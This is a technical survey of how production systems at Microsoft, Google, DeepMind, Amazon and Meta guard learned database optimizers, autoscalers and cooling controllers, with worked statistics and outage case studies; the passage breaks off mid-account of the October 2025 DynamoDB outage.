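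By 2022 Microsoft had put a learned steering method, QO-Advisor, into production on SCOPE. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes how QO-Advisor moves the search for better plans into a large offline pipeline, so that much of the trial and error can happen before a new plan reaches a customer's job. The system uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks one option for each situation and learns from how well that option did. Microsoft had QO-Advisor on by default for production workloads, which suggests the company trusted it but doesn't show how many regressions got through.

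*Eraser* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds a check to existing learned optimizers. Weng and colleagues attribute these optimizers' regressions to models that fit some of their training data poorly and generalize badly to new queries. According to its code page, Eraser is meant to roughly match PostgreSQL, a widely used traditional database, on workloads where the learned optimizer does worse than PostgreSQL, and to change little where it does better. This is demanding because the check has to recognize which case applies. The code page lists PerfGuard among the learned optimizers that Eraser can guard. A model that compares two plans can also be used to choose between them, and its mistakes then need a guardrail too.

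### Fixed rules and trained detectors on new databases

The most detailed recent test of these predictions concerns indexes. An index tuner can use the optimizer to get the plan it would choose if a certain index existed, along with the plan's estimated cost, without building the index. The estimate may be badly wrong. Ding, Das and colleagues (2019), in *AI Meets AI*, found that in about 20–30% of cases, a plan with a lower estimated cost was actually slower, sometimes by a factor of two or more. They trained a model on past runs to catch these cases.

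In *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, Wu, Dutt and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested how well such models work on databases they were not trained on. They took 724 queries from four benchmarks and ten real databases, and ran each one before and after building the indexes that a tuner recommended for it. Total running time fell from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 queries regressed, and on three of the 14 databases the total time rose by as much as 17%. Adding indexes one at a time, as a cloud service may have to, sometimes gave worse results. On one real database, the running time summed over all steps rose from 8.73 hours to 13.32.

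They then tested three trained detectors, each time holding one database out of training and testing on it. Two of the three caught no regressions on almost every database. Their accuracy still looked good because regressions are rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right on about 94% of the 724 queries. The third, based on the model of Ding and colleagues, caught some regressions but also rejected useful indexes, which sometimes made it worse than having no detector. A conformal margin of error would not solve this problem, because a new database breaks the assumption that calibration and live data are exchangeable.

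Wu and colleagues examined the plans and found that a few patterns accounted for most of the regressions. The main one is the mistake in the Oslo example. A new index makes repeated lookups seem efficient, so the optimizer switches to them, but there are far more rows than it estimated. Their alternative detector is a fixed rule that checks for this pattern and corrects the estimate with row counts recorded when the old plan ran.

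Suppose the optimizer expects a step to produce 100 rows, but the same step produced 5,000 in the old plan. The rule calculates a factor of 5,000/100 = 50. If the new plan spends 10 units of cost on finding the customers, 20 on the lookups and 2 on combining the results, its corrected cost is

$$10 + 50 \times 20 + 50 \times 2 = 1{,}110,$$

compared with an original estimate of 32. If the old plan costs 400 after the same kind of correction, the rule predicts a regression and the database keeps the old plan.

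The table shows how much each method reduced total query time in two of the tests.

| Method | A standard benchmark, all indexes at once | A real database, one index at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the new indexes | 33% | 14% |
| Trained detector | 40% | 15% |
| Fixed rule | 53% | 41.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of each outcome | 59% | 41.8% |

These are two of the better results for the rule. On many of the other databases the two detectors performed about equally, and on one the trained detector did better. The rule also had an advantage unrelated to its being a rule, because it used the recorded row counts and the trained detectors did not. The researchers found the pattern in the same data they used to test the rule, so the rule may do less well elsewhere. But when they built the same indexes in PostgreSQL instead of Microsoft's database, the pattern still appeared in about 60% to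 100% of regressions in most of the tests.

### Building an index and taking it back

A prediction can be wrong, so a database service can also apply the change and measure its effect. Microsoft does this in Azure SQL Database, which runs databases for customers. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reported that the indexing service had been generally available for more than two years, and that it recommended indexes for every database, built them automatically for a large fraction and significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands.

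Wu and colleagues cite the same work as finding that around 11% of the indexes the service created had to be reverted because queries became slower. This is among the few figures for how often a guardrail on a production system has had to undo automated decisions. It counts only the regressions that the check detected, so it leaves out any that were missed and may include some harmless indexes built just before a slow period.

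Microsoft describes the tuning as based on AI and machine learning, but index tuners typically rank indexes by the optimizer's cost estimates, so it is unclear how much a trained model contributes to each choice. The guardrail measures query performance, so it would work the same way however the index was chosen.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the service starts building an index when the database is lightly used. Validation then takes 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the affected queries run. The service removes the index if performance gets worse or does not improve significantly. The second condition makes the check stricter than most of the guardrails described so far, which act only after harm. This strictness suits indexes because even an index that brings no benefit takes up space and slows down writes.

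Customers feel the regression until the service detects and reverses it. An older Microsoft announcement says an update cut the time to notice and reverse a bad change from about 12 hours to an hour or less. Suppose the affected query makes up 2% of a service's requests, and every run misses its time limit while the bad index is in place. Over 12 hours, this equals 14.4 minutes of complete failure, or a third of the monthly error budget for a 99.9% target. Over one hour, it equals 1.2 minutes, or about 3% of the budget.

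The database consultancy Virtual-DBA investigated one such reversal. A new index had increased the resources used by the affected queries by 108%, because the database had to update the index during frequent bulk inserts. Total resource use across the database rose by only 3.9%. If nothing else changed, the affected queries had accounted for about 3.6% of that total before the index was added, so a monitor that tracked only the total could easily have mistaken the regression for ordinary variation. The service reversed the change automatically, but its reports did not identify the slow query, so the consultants had to find it in the database's own records.

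If an engineer applies a recommendation by typing the command into the database, the service neither validates nor reverses the change. Applying it through Microsoft's web portal does trigger validation, according to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018). Engineers who prefer to review changes themselves may therefore have less protection than those who let the service apply them, unless they use the portal.

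Automatic index creation is off by default in Azure SQL Database but on by default in the newer SQL database in Microsoft Fabric. Azure SQL Database does turn on automatic plan correction by default. When a query's plan changes and the query becomes slower, this feature forces the database to return to the last plan that worked well. This fallback is unusually safe because that plan has already run on the same database. The same mechanism could reverse a learned optimizer's plan as easily as a traditional optimizer's. The database then monitors the forced plan and, according to Microsoft's *Describe automatic tuning*, drops it if it does no better than the plan it replaced.

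### How many runs a revert test needs

Running times vary even when nothing has changed, so the system has to decide whether a slowdown is real. theSQLSith (2026), in *Query plan regressions got you down?*, a post on Microsoft's SQL Server blog, explains that plan correction now uses Welch's t-test by default in Azure and in SQL Server 2025. The test divides the difference between two averages by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

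$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average time, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs, before (1) and after (2) the change. At the usual 5% significance level, a value above about 2 counts as a real slowdown.

Take a query that averages 100 ms before a change, with a standard deviation of 30 ms, and 118 ms afterward, with a standard deviation of 40 ms. With 40 runs on each side,

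$$t = \frac{18}{\sqrt{900/40 + 1600/40}} = \frac{18}{7.9} \approx 2.28,$$

and the test detects the slowdown. With 10 runs on each side, the same averages give 1.14, and the test misses it.

Chance also affects the result, because a sample of 40 runs will not always show the full 18 ms slowdown. The table assumes that the query really is 18 ms slower and shows how often the test would detect this. The second column shows how often the query would have to run to reach the number of runs in that row within the 72-hour validation period.

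| Runs on each side | Query runs every | $t$ if the averages are 100 and 118 ms | Chance of detecting the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 hours | 0.62 | Under 10% |
| 10 | 7 hours | 1.14 | About 19% |
| 40 | 1.8 hours | 2.28 | About 61% |
| 100 | 43 minutes | 3.60 | About 95% |

An 18% slowdown in a nightly report would therefore almost always go undetected. With only three runs before the change and three after, and the same variation, the average would have to rise by more than 80 ms before the test detected the slowdown. A quarterly report probably would not run during validation, and *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* notes that, in 2018, the service did not review an index again after the validation period. Rare queries account for few requests, so missing them uses little of an error budget, but they can still matter a great deal to the people who need the results.

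Frequent queries can cause false alarms instead. If an index has no effect on any of a database's 200 queries, a two-sided test at the 5% level will find about five of them slower by chance, and a service that reverted after any alarm would undo nearly every change. Requiring a minimum effect size helps. *Describe automatic tuning* lists an estimated saving of more than 10 seconds of processor time among the conditions for forcing an older plan. If that figure is a total over all runs, a slowdown of 18 ms per run would take about 560 runs to reach it.

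The t-test replaced a cruder rule, which compared the difference in averages with three standard deviations and needed at least 15 runs of each plan. With a standard deviation of 30 ms, the average would have to rise by 90 ms, from 100 to 190, for the old rule to detect a slowdown. It would have missed the 18 ms slowdown regardless of the number of runs, because more runs make the average more precise but do not reduce the variation between individual runs. The newer method can start after three runs of the new plan, and if the result is uncertain, it waits for more runs and tests again.

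theSQLSith expects these repeated checks to reduce both missed regressions and false alarms, but gives no measured rates for either. Repetition can also work against a test. An ordinary 5% test applied five times to a growing set of data, at equal intervals, raises a false alarm about 14% of the time unless its designers compensate for this. For plan correction the cost of a false alarm is fairly small, because the database only goes back to a plan that worked before.

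### Slow runs that finish too late to count

theSQLSith describes a more serious weakness in both versions of the test. The check starts once a certain number of runs have finished, and the fastest runs finish first. In the blog's example, a plan change drives a server's processor use from 10% to 100%. Fifteen runs of the query complete within milliseconds, and the check detects no problem. Other runs of the same query take minutes or time out, and their measurements arrive after the decision.

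The first 15 runs to finish underrepresent the slow requests that determine tail latency, and collecting the first 100 instead would not necessarily remove this bias. Microsoft's remedy is an optional second check five minutes after the plan change, when more of the slow runs have finished or timed out. Engineers can turn it on for a whole server in SQL Server 2022 and later, but in Azure SQL Database they have to turn it on for each query, so they need to know in advance which queries are at risk.

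Even after a longer wait, the test still compares averages. In the earlier example, a learned policy that answers 98.5% of requests in 15 ms and the rest in 200 ms replaces one that always takes 20 ms. If these were two plans for the same query, a t-test on running times would typically show after about 400 runs that the new plan was faster on average, and the service would keep a plan whose p99 was ten times as high. Catching this would require a separate check on the slowest runs, such as the share that exceed 100 ms. About six of the 400 runs would exceed that limit under the new plan, compared with none under the old one.

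## Reports from operators of scaling and cooling systems

An operator cannot rerun a day of production under a second autoscaler the way a database can rerun a query under a second plan. Companies that describe learned controllers at full scale therefore usually compare different jobs, different days, or the present with the past. Their reports cover far more machines than the experiments described so far, but it is harder to tell from them what the guardrails contributed. Such reports are also fairly rare. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* found that, of the studies on scaling and resource management whose level of evidence it could determine, 14.6% were supported by production data or deployments.

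### Memory limits at Google

Google's internal cloud runs each program, or job, as a set of tasks spread over many machines. Each task has limits on processor time and memory. The system may slow down a task that exceeds its processor limit and may kill one that exceeds its memory limit (an out-of-memory error), so engineers who set limits by hand tend to request much more than they need. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Google built to set these limits automatically. At the time, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of resource use across Google's machines.

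Autopilot has two main methods for choosing a limit. The first, the moving-window recommender, is a fixed formula that gives recent measurements more weight than old ones. Memory data loses half its weight every 48 hours, and processor data every 12 hours. For a job that tolerates few out-of-memory errors, the formula takes a high percentile of past memory use, adds a safety margin of 10–15%, and then uses the highest result from the past hour.

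The second recommender learns which settings suit each job. It runs many simple models side by side, which differ in how quickly they forget old data and how large a margin they add. Each model looks for the limit $L$ with the lowest cost,

$$w_o\,o(L) + w_u\,u(L) + w_\Delta\,\Delta(L),$$

where $o$ counts recent measurements above the limit, $u$ counts those below it, and $\Delta$ is 1 if the limit would change and 0 if it would not. The weights $w$ roughly reflect the cost of slowing a service down, the cost of idle machines and the disruption of moving tasks. The recommender then works out how well each model's limits would have suited the job so far and mostly lets the best one decide, with a penalty for switching models.

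Autopilot can score all the models because a task's memory use usually shows whether a given limit would have been enough. If a task peaked at 9 GB, a 10 GB limit would have been enough but an 8 GB limit would not. Most controllers in earlier sections lack this advantage. An autoscaler, for example, changes the queues it later measures. Khilji and colleagues class Autopilot as a heuristic with some machine learning added, which seems fair. Google wanted models simple enough that it could explain each limit to the job's owner.

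Job owners can set upper and lower bounds on the limits that Autopilot's recommenders choose. When Autopilot changes the number of tasks, it delays cuts by using the highest recent recommendation. Kubernetes does the same over five minutes, but about 40% of Autopilot jobs use a period of two days and 35% use three. A recommendation that is too low for one afternoon therefore has no effect on those jobs. Once cuts begin, the default setting spreads them out so that the number of tasks halves in an hour.

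Google also limits the damage a new recommender could do. Engineers first simulate it on recorded data, then run it beside the live system and log its recommendations without acting on them. Next they let it set limits for a few users in one cluster. If a job fails there, the load balancer can send its traffic to other clusters. Finally, they roll the recommender out cluster by cluster, with hours between steps, and they can reverse the rollout. Throughout, they pay special attention to the jobs the recommender handles worst, which has exposed bugs that averages might have hidden.

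### What the Autopilot figures compare

The table shows one month of results for four groups of 5,000 jobs. A task with a hard limit is terminated as soon as it exceeds the limit, while a task with a soft limit is terminated only if the machine is running short of memory. The last column counts the days on which errors terminated at least four tasks or a seventh of a job's tasks, whichever was greater.

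| How the job got its limits | Average unused memory | Errors per task per day | Days with serious effects on a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 862 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 1,059 |
| Moving-window formula | 31% | 0.002 | 142 |
| Learned recommender | 23% | 0.013 | 109 |

Rzadca and colleagues emphasize the improvement over limits set by hand. The last two rows of the table are more useful for judging a learned controller, because they compare it with the formula, the simple policy that could replace it. At the average rates in the table, a task that uses 10 GB would have a limit of 18.5 GB when engineers set a soft limit by hand, 14.5 GB under the formula and 13 GB under the learned recommender. The formula alone accounts for almost three quarters of the saving.

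The learned recommender also had over six times as many errors per task as the formula, but about a quarter fewer days with serious effects. Google intended something like this, because allowing occasional errors in jobs with enough other tasks to take over the work saves memory. Operators would therefore judge the recommender differently depending on whether they counted errors or badly affected jobs.

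Jobs were not randomly assigned to the four groups because moving a large production job to Autopilot required its owner's consent. For the same reason, Google ran randomized tests only on small groups. Rzadca and colleagues identify two resulting biases. Autopilot gives all its jobs soft limits, which may prevent some errors however well it chooses the limits. Owners may also have kept manual limits on jobs that Autopilot handled badly, which would make manual limits look worse than they are.

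To reduce the second bias, the researchers followed 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in the same month. Average unused memory fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after. Job-days with at least one error fell from 348 to 48. This comparison is better because it compares each job with itself. However, almost all the jobs had hard limits before the move, so the change to soft limits could explain part of the drop in errors. The sample also includes only jobs that moved successfully, though Rzadca and colleagues say that most did.

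All these figures concern memory, which the researchers chose because out-of-memory errors are easy to measure. They do not show how Autopilot's processor limits affected tail latency. Most also cover only jobs that ran for at least a month, but among jobs in their first day, those with more than 1.5 hours of total running time had more errors than established jobs.

### Cooling data centers

A bad cooling decision can affect a whole building, while a bad memory limit kills a task that another machine can restart within seconds. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-center operators. Gamble and Gao report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that the system was by then applying the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to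 predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system picks the action that should use the least energy within its safety limits.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The system estimates its uncertainty about each possible action and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- Two layers of checks examine the chosen action. The program in the cloud applies limits set by the operators, and the control system at the data center then applies its own.
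- The cloud program and the data center stay in constant communication.
- A monitor watches for violations of the safety limits.
- If the AI violates a limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
- Each switch happens smoothly, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- The conventional rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Google checks the AI's instructions against safety limits in the cloud and again on site, so the on-site check can still reject a dangerous instruction if a cloud fault disables the first. Each check also protects against a mistaken limit in the other, unless the people who set the limits made the same mistake in both. Google confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings for more safety.

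The system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch than the data centers had used before, and about 30% less after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional training data, but they compare against a historical baseline, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment could have contributed. Their announcement gives no count of violations or of switches to the backup.

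*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticized Google's 2016 claim of 40% savings for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in another production data center in 2025. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites.

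### A later test in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar algorithm in much more detail. DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested it on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use building for three months each. The AI and Trane's conventional rules controlled each plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each change of control and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under the AI, one plant used 9% less energy and the other used 13% less.

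These savings are much smaller than 30%, but the buildings were different, and Trane's rules were harder to beat because it had tuned them beforehand. The result is better evidence that the AI saved energy, because the two controllers faced similar conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts it as two field experiments but not as a lasting deployment. The survey does not count Google's data centers as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, since the controller there may have used prediction alone. This distinction matters little for guardrails, because trained networks chose the actions in either case.

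The AI had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on future measurements. Software could enforce the action limits exactly, but the controller had to predict whether an action would break a measurement limit. Ten networks made each prediction, and the controller rejected an action if the average of their predictions plus one standard deviation exceeded the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the sum is 44.8°F and the controller may take the action. If the standard deviation is 0.8°F, the sum is 45.3°F and the controller rejects it. Unlike the 15% threshold used with Sinan, this rule depends on how close the prediction is to the limit.

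If the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or found no permitted action, the conventional rules took over automatically. Either company could also stop the AI by hand, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on. The building's control system made its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. Fixed rules chose how many chillers to run, because the plant could turn chillers on and off no more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

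Luo and colleagues also report problems with the guardrails themselves. The building managers had never needed to write down all their requirements as formulas, and some of the resulting limits contradicted each other, which left the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the conventional rules took routinely, and some were so tight that both the AI and the conventional controller violated them. The engineers relaxed these limits during the trial. An operator who saw only a record of violations and returns to conventional control might have blamed the AI for problems that the limits caused.

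The AI also learned to work around badly calibrated sensors. The sensors in the chillers read 2°F higher than the main sensor, to which the 45°F limit applied, so the AI set the chillers to 47°F and the main sensor read 45°F. This saved energy and was within the rules. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been 2°F too warm, and a guardrail that relied on that sensor would not have detected it.

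Luo and colleagues found a problem with training a model on decisions made by rules, as AWARE does. They had about ten times as much data from the conventional rules as from the AI, but the rules kept choosing the same settings, so models trained on that data learned to ignore the effect of their own actions. They got better results by training only on data collected while the AI was in control. Keeping a model away from the controls until it is ready is safer for the plant, but the data collected in the meantime can vary too little to train the model well.

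Luo and colleagues did not test the AI with individual safeguards removed, because the weather varied too much for a short trial to show the difference. Both controllers satisfied the limits on future measurements most of the time, at similar rates. Luo and colleagues do not report how often control switched from the AI to the conventional rules.

### Amazon's forecast-only mode

Amazon's predictive scaling uses the larger of the server counts proposed by a forecast and a reactive rule, so either can compensate when the other is too low. If a faulty measurement makes the reactive rule propose too few servers, the forecast can keep the number up. A brief fault may not affect the forecast, because AWS updates it only every six hours. But only the reactive rule can remove servers, so a customer who uses the forecast alone will keep paying for servers after load falls.

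New policies start in forecast-only mode, in which AWS publishes the forecast but does not act on it. The customer has to change the setting before the forecast can add a server. AWS's *Evaluate your predictive scaling policies* explains how to use this period. For each past hour, AWS estimates how many servers the group needed:

$$\text{required servers} = \frac{\text{actual servers} \times \text{measured utilization}}{\text{target utilization}}.$$

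If ten servers ran at 30% utilization and the target is 60%, five would have been enough. AWS compares the forecast with this estimate and reports whether using the forecast would have improved availability or reduced cost, giving availability more weight. It evaluates the past two weeks by default, and customers can choose any period from two days to eight weeks.

This comparison takes little computation and can catch a forecast that does not suit a service, but it has limitations. The formula assumes that doubling the servers halves their utilization, which would be wrong if a shared database were the bottleneck. It also underestimates demand during a shortage, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. For ten servers at 100% utilization, the formula gives a requirement of 17, even if demand would have kept 25 busy. SmartHarvest had the same problem with customers who used all their cores.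 The comparison covers only capacity, so a customer with a latency target has to check separately whether the target utilization is low enough.

AWS warns that the evaluation is likely to be biased if the policy was active during part of the period, because the policy has already influenced the number of servers. The evaluation is therefore most reliable before a customer relies on the forecast and less reliable afterward, when a software update or new traffic pattern may have made the forecast worse.

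The group's maximum size is the main protection against a forecast that is too high, but customers can let AWS raise it automatically. In AWS's example, with a 10% buffer, a forecast of 50 servers raises the maximum from 40 to 55. The new maximum stays until someone lowers it, so one badly inflated forecast could weaken the spending limit for every later forecast. AWS advises caution with this option. Its documentation describes how the product should behave but gives no figures on how often customers' forecasts are wrong or how often the reactive rule has to correct them.

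### A forecast at Meta and a correction at Google

Meta published a more revealing account in November 2026, *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues). The paper describes a system that forecasts the load on each service for the next 30 minutes by combining the daily pattern from the past four days with a correction for recent changes. The system fits a new model for every forecast in less than half a second, then discards it. It makes more than 900,000 predictions an hour.

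The autoscaler adds a buffer to each forecast and provides capacity for

$$\hat{y} + \alpha\sigma,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's errors on its training data, and $\alpha$ is a safety factor that Meta can adjust for each service. If the forecast is 100,000 requests a second, $\sigma$ is 3,000 and $\alpha$ is 2, the service gets enough capacity for 106,000. The buffer depends on errors from the past four days, so it may be too small just after a product launch changes the traffic. Gao and colleagues say the system adapts to such changes within 60 to 90 minutes, compared with one to two days for its predecessor. That is still longer than the 43 minutes of complete failure that a 99.9% target allows in a month.

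Meta added two of its safeguards after the model sometimes removed too much capacity during quiet periods, which risked a shortage when demand returned. Engineers reduced the weight of the correction for recent changes and limited how much capacity the autoscaler could remove in each 30-minute cycle. They found that a 5% limit worked well. At that rate, a group of 1,000 servers takes almost seven hours to halve, and it still has at least 902 servers if demand rebounds within an hour.

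Engineers caused another regression by adding an input to the model that counts events in which Meta moves work off a group of servers. The input improved forecasts for services that store data, but it made the model underestimate demand more often for some services that do not, because those services had no such events. Meta concluded that it should test changes separately on each category of service, since an improvement in the overall average can hide a regression in one category.

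Before using the new system for its web service, Meta ran it alongside the old one for two weeks without acting on its forecasts. It then applied the forecasts to 10%, 50% and then all of the traffic. Gao and colleagues report a 3.6% gain in efficiency for the web service, equal to 18,000 to 19,000 servers, and estimate savings of 118,000 servers a day across the company. They do not explain how they calculated the company-wide estimate.

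The evidence on reliability is thinner. Gao and colleagues report that underestimates became rarer and smaller but give no numbers. Their published accuracy test compares the current method with the earlier production version on nine services, using the last fifth of four days of data, or about 350 predictions. Average error fell from 8.2% to 6.7%, but this measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. They also say that constant retraining removes the need to monitor for distribution shift, yet Meta built alerts for rising errors and more frequent underestimates. The alerts seem wise, because retraining can respond to a change only after it has begun to affect the data.

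*LAVA* (2024) describes a system, deployed across Google's cloud, that places customers' virtual machines on servers according to predictions of how long they will run. The system updates these predictions as time passes, whereas an earlier approach made one prediction at the start and treated it as fixed. If a virtual machine expected to run for two hours is still running after three, the system can revise its estimate and use the new one in later decisions. This limits how long it acts on a wrong prediction, without needing a separate fallback policy.

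### Missing trigger rates

The survey *GenAI for Systems* (2026) reports that production systems that manage memory typically combine learned components with rule-based checks, deterministic fallback policies and monitoring. The operators described here follow a similar pattern. That they use guardrails is evidence that experienced engineers consider them worth the drawbacks, but none of them reports how often a guardrail acted, as Microsoft did when it reported that about 11% of automatic indexes in Azure SQL were reverted. They also don't report tests with and without guardrails, like those done for SOL.

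Even a well-measured saving is hard to interpret when a report omits how often the fallback took over. Suppose two operators each report that a learned controller uses 9% less energy than conventional rules. At the first, the model was in control all the time. At the second, the fallback policy was in control for 40% of the time and saved nothing, so the model must have saved 15% while it ran. The first operator has a dependable model, but its fallback has never been used in production. The second has a fallback with extensive production use, but either its model often fails or its guardrail often interrupts a model that is working well.

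A record without serious incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because serious incidents are rare anyway. If a controller at one site caused an average of four serious incidents a year, at random times, it would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in nine months. Observing many sites helps, but less if they all run the same software and could fail together.

Companies also choose what to publish. They have little reason to write a paper about a learned controller they abandoned, and when they keep one, they have good reason to emphasize the savings. For example, the survey of cloud research cites a deployment at Alibaba for 10% higher processor use and resource costs more than 20% lower, but those figures don't measure slow requests. Admissions of trouble deserve more weight because they bring the company no obvious benefit. Meta's limit on cuts and the contradictory rules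 in the cooling trial are therefore some of the most useful evidence in these reports. They show that deployed models make mistakes that fixed limits can contain, and that the limits can also be wrong.

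## Outages and failures caused by fallbacks

Companies seldom publish how often their fallbacks helped, but they explain some large outages in detail. In several of these accounts, a fallback or guardrail caused much of the damage. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at AWS, argues in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* that online services should almost never use fallbacks, by which he means a different way of getting the same result when the normal way fails.

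### The fallback that stopped Amazon's website

Around 2001, Amazon began showing shipping speeds for the products on its website. The web servers looked these up in a supply-chain database, which could not keep up because some pages listed 25 or more products. Engineers therefore gave each web server a cache, a program that keeps copies of earlier answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

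The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. No pages loaded, because the web servers were all waiting for it. Amazon's fulfillment centers relied on the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give figures that help explain why nobody noticed the danger earlier. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support up to 3,000 if a cache handles 90% of them. Suppose 100 web servers, each with its own cache, share such a database and together receive 2,000 requests a second, so that 200 reach the database. If one server's cache fails, the database gets 218, so an engineer who tested the fallback by switching off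 one cache would have seen it work. The database can handle the 290 requests that arrive when five caches fail, but a sixth failure overloads it. If all 100 fail, it gets 2,000, almost seven times what it can handle.

Gabrielson uses the outage to argue that fallbacks are hard to test, since the failure that matters may involve many machines at once. They also run so rarely that a bug can stay hidden for years, and by then the engineers who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), an earlier version of the argument from an internal Amazon blog, adds that unused code decays as disks fill up, configuration files go missing, or changes elsewhere break something. Gabrielson also considers falling back to the database illogical. Amazon had added the caches because the database could not handle the traffic, so it had no reason to expect the database to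 do so in an emergency.

*Modes Considered Harmful* recommends doing the slow, safe thing every time. For example, a program that saves a message to disk when delivery fails should instead save every message to disk before trying to send it. Applied literally, this advice would rule out most learned controllers, because the slow, safe thing is usually the old policy.

Gabrielson is less strict about fallbacks in a later article. If a service really needs a second method, he recommends running both continuously and using answers from each, perhaps choosing at random, so that engineers notice when either breaks. AWS's predictive scaling comes close to this, since its reactive rule always runs alongside the forecast. Sinan's simple backup autoscaler also ran in parallel with the model, but calculating its decisions did not test what would happen when the system carried them out.

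### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Restarting the failed caches may not end an outage like Amazon's. If the restarted caches are empty, requests still go to the database. If those requests time out before the database answers, the caches stay empty and the overload continues. Huang and colleagues reproduced this with a small web application, and counted a run as a failure if it had not recovered after an hour.

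In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has ended. "Metastable Failures in the Wild" reports that retries formed this loop in more than half of the real incidents it covers. Requests time out, clients send them again, and the extra requests cause more timeouts.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including one case at Twitter. They had to judge some cases from incomplete descriptions. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests, before the service could recover.

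A very small difference in conditions can determine whether a system recovers or collapses. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues briefly took processor time away from the main server of a replicated database, whose clients retried each request up to four times.

| Processor time removed | Duration | Normal load (requests per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 | Recovered |
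| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 | Stayed overloaded, with about 600 successes per second |
| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 4,200 | Recovered |

The exact thresholds apply only to this setup, but they show that a monitor's detection time can matter more than the earlier calculations suggested. Those calculations assumed that each request arrived only once. Under that assumption, a fallback policy that can handle 3,600 requests a second could clear the queue at a load of 3,000 a second. If clients give up on slow requests and retry up to twice, the load can reach 9,000 a second, and the queue keeps growing under the same fallback.

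Huang and colleagues prove that a system will always recover after the trigger ends if its normal load is below

$$\frac{C}{w_L \times w_C},$$

where $C$ is its normal capacity, $w_L$ is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and $w_C$ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. With a capacity of 3,600, up to two retries per request and no loss of capacity, the limit is 3,600/3 = 1,200 requests a second. A service that normally receives 3,000 is therefore at risk. If a rule kept retries below 10% of ordinary traffic, the limit would rise to about 3,270 and this particular loop could not sustain itself.

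Operators commonly run services above the limit because spare capacity is expensive. A learned controller that saves money by raising utilization moves the service further above that limit.

A guardrail can also overload the system it protects. Heimdall's uncertainty gate, for example, sent about 5% of disk reads to both drives. If the drives were 60% busy, the duplicates would raise that to at most 63%. Hypothetically, though, a software update could make every read look unfamiliar to the gate, which would double the traffic to 120% of what the drives can handle. If the gate's inputs included recent read times, the resulting delays would also look unfamiliar, so the gate might keep duplicating reads after engineers had reversed the update. An easy way to prevent this would be to cap duplicates at 10% of reads, which would keep the drives at most 66% busy.

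Gabrielson prefers to send duplicates all the time, so that a failure adds no load. That would be impossible with drives that are already 60% busy. In *Some risks of coordinating only sometimes*, Brooker also recommends doing a constant amount of work, and accepts that much of it will be wasted. His other precautions are to design systems that can carry on as they are when they lose contact with a central controller, and to limit how far a failure can spread. For an autoscaler, carrying on could mean keeping the current number of replicas, which adds no load but is only safe while demand stays within their capacity.

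### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Deterministic automation can fail badly even when engineers have built checks into it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes an outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, to ordinary software and does not mention a learned model. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates a name into the addresses of machines.

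One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the plans into the directory, so that the system could survive the loss of one. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that it was newer than the last one applied. The outage happened as follows:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found that it was newer, and began updating a long list of directory entries. It was unusually slow.
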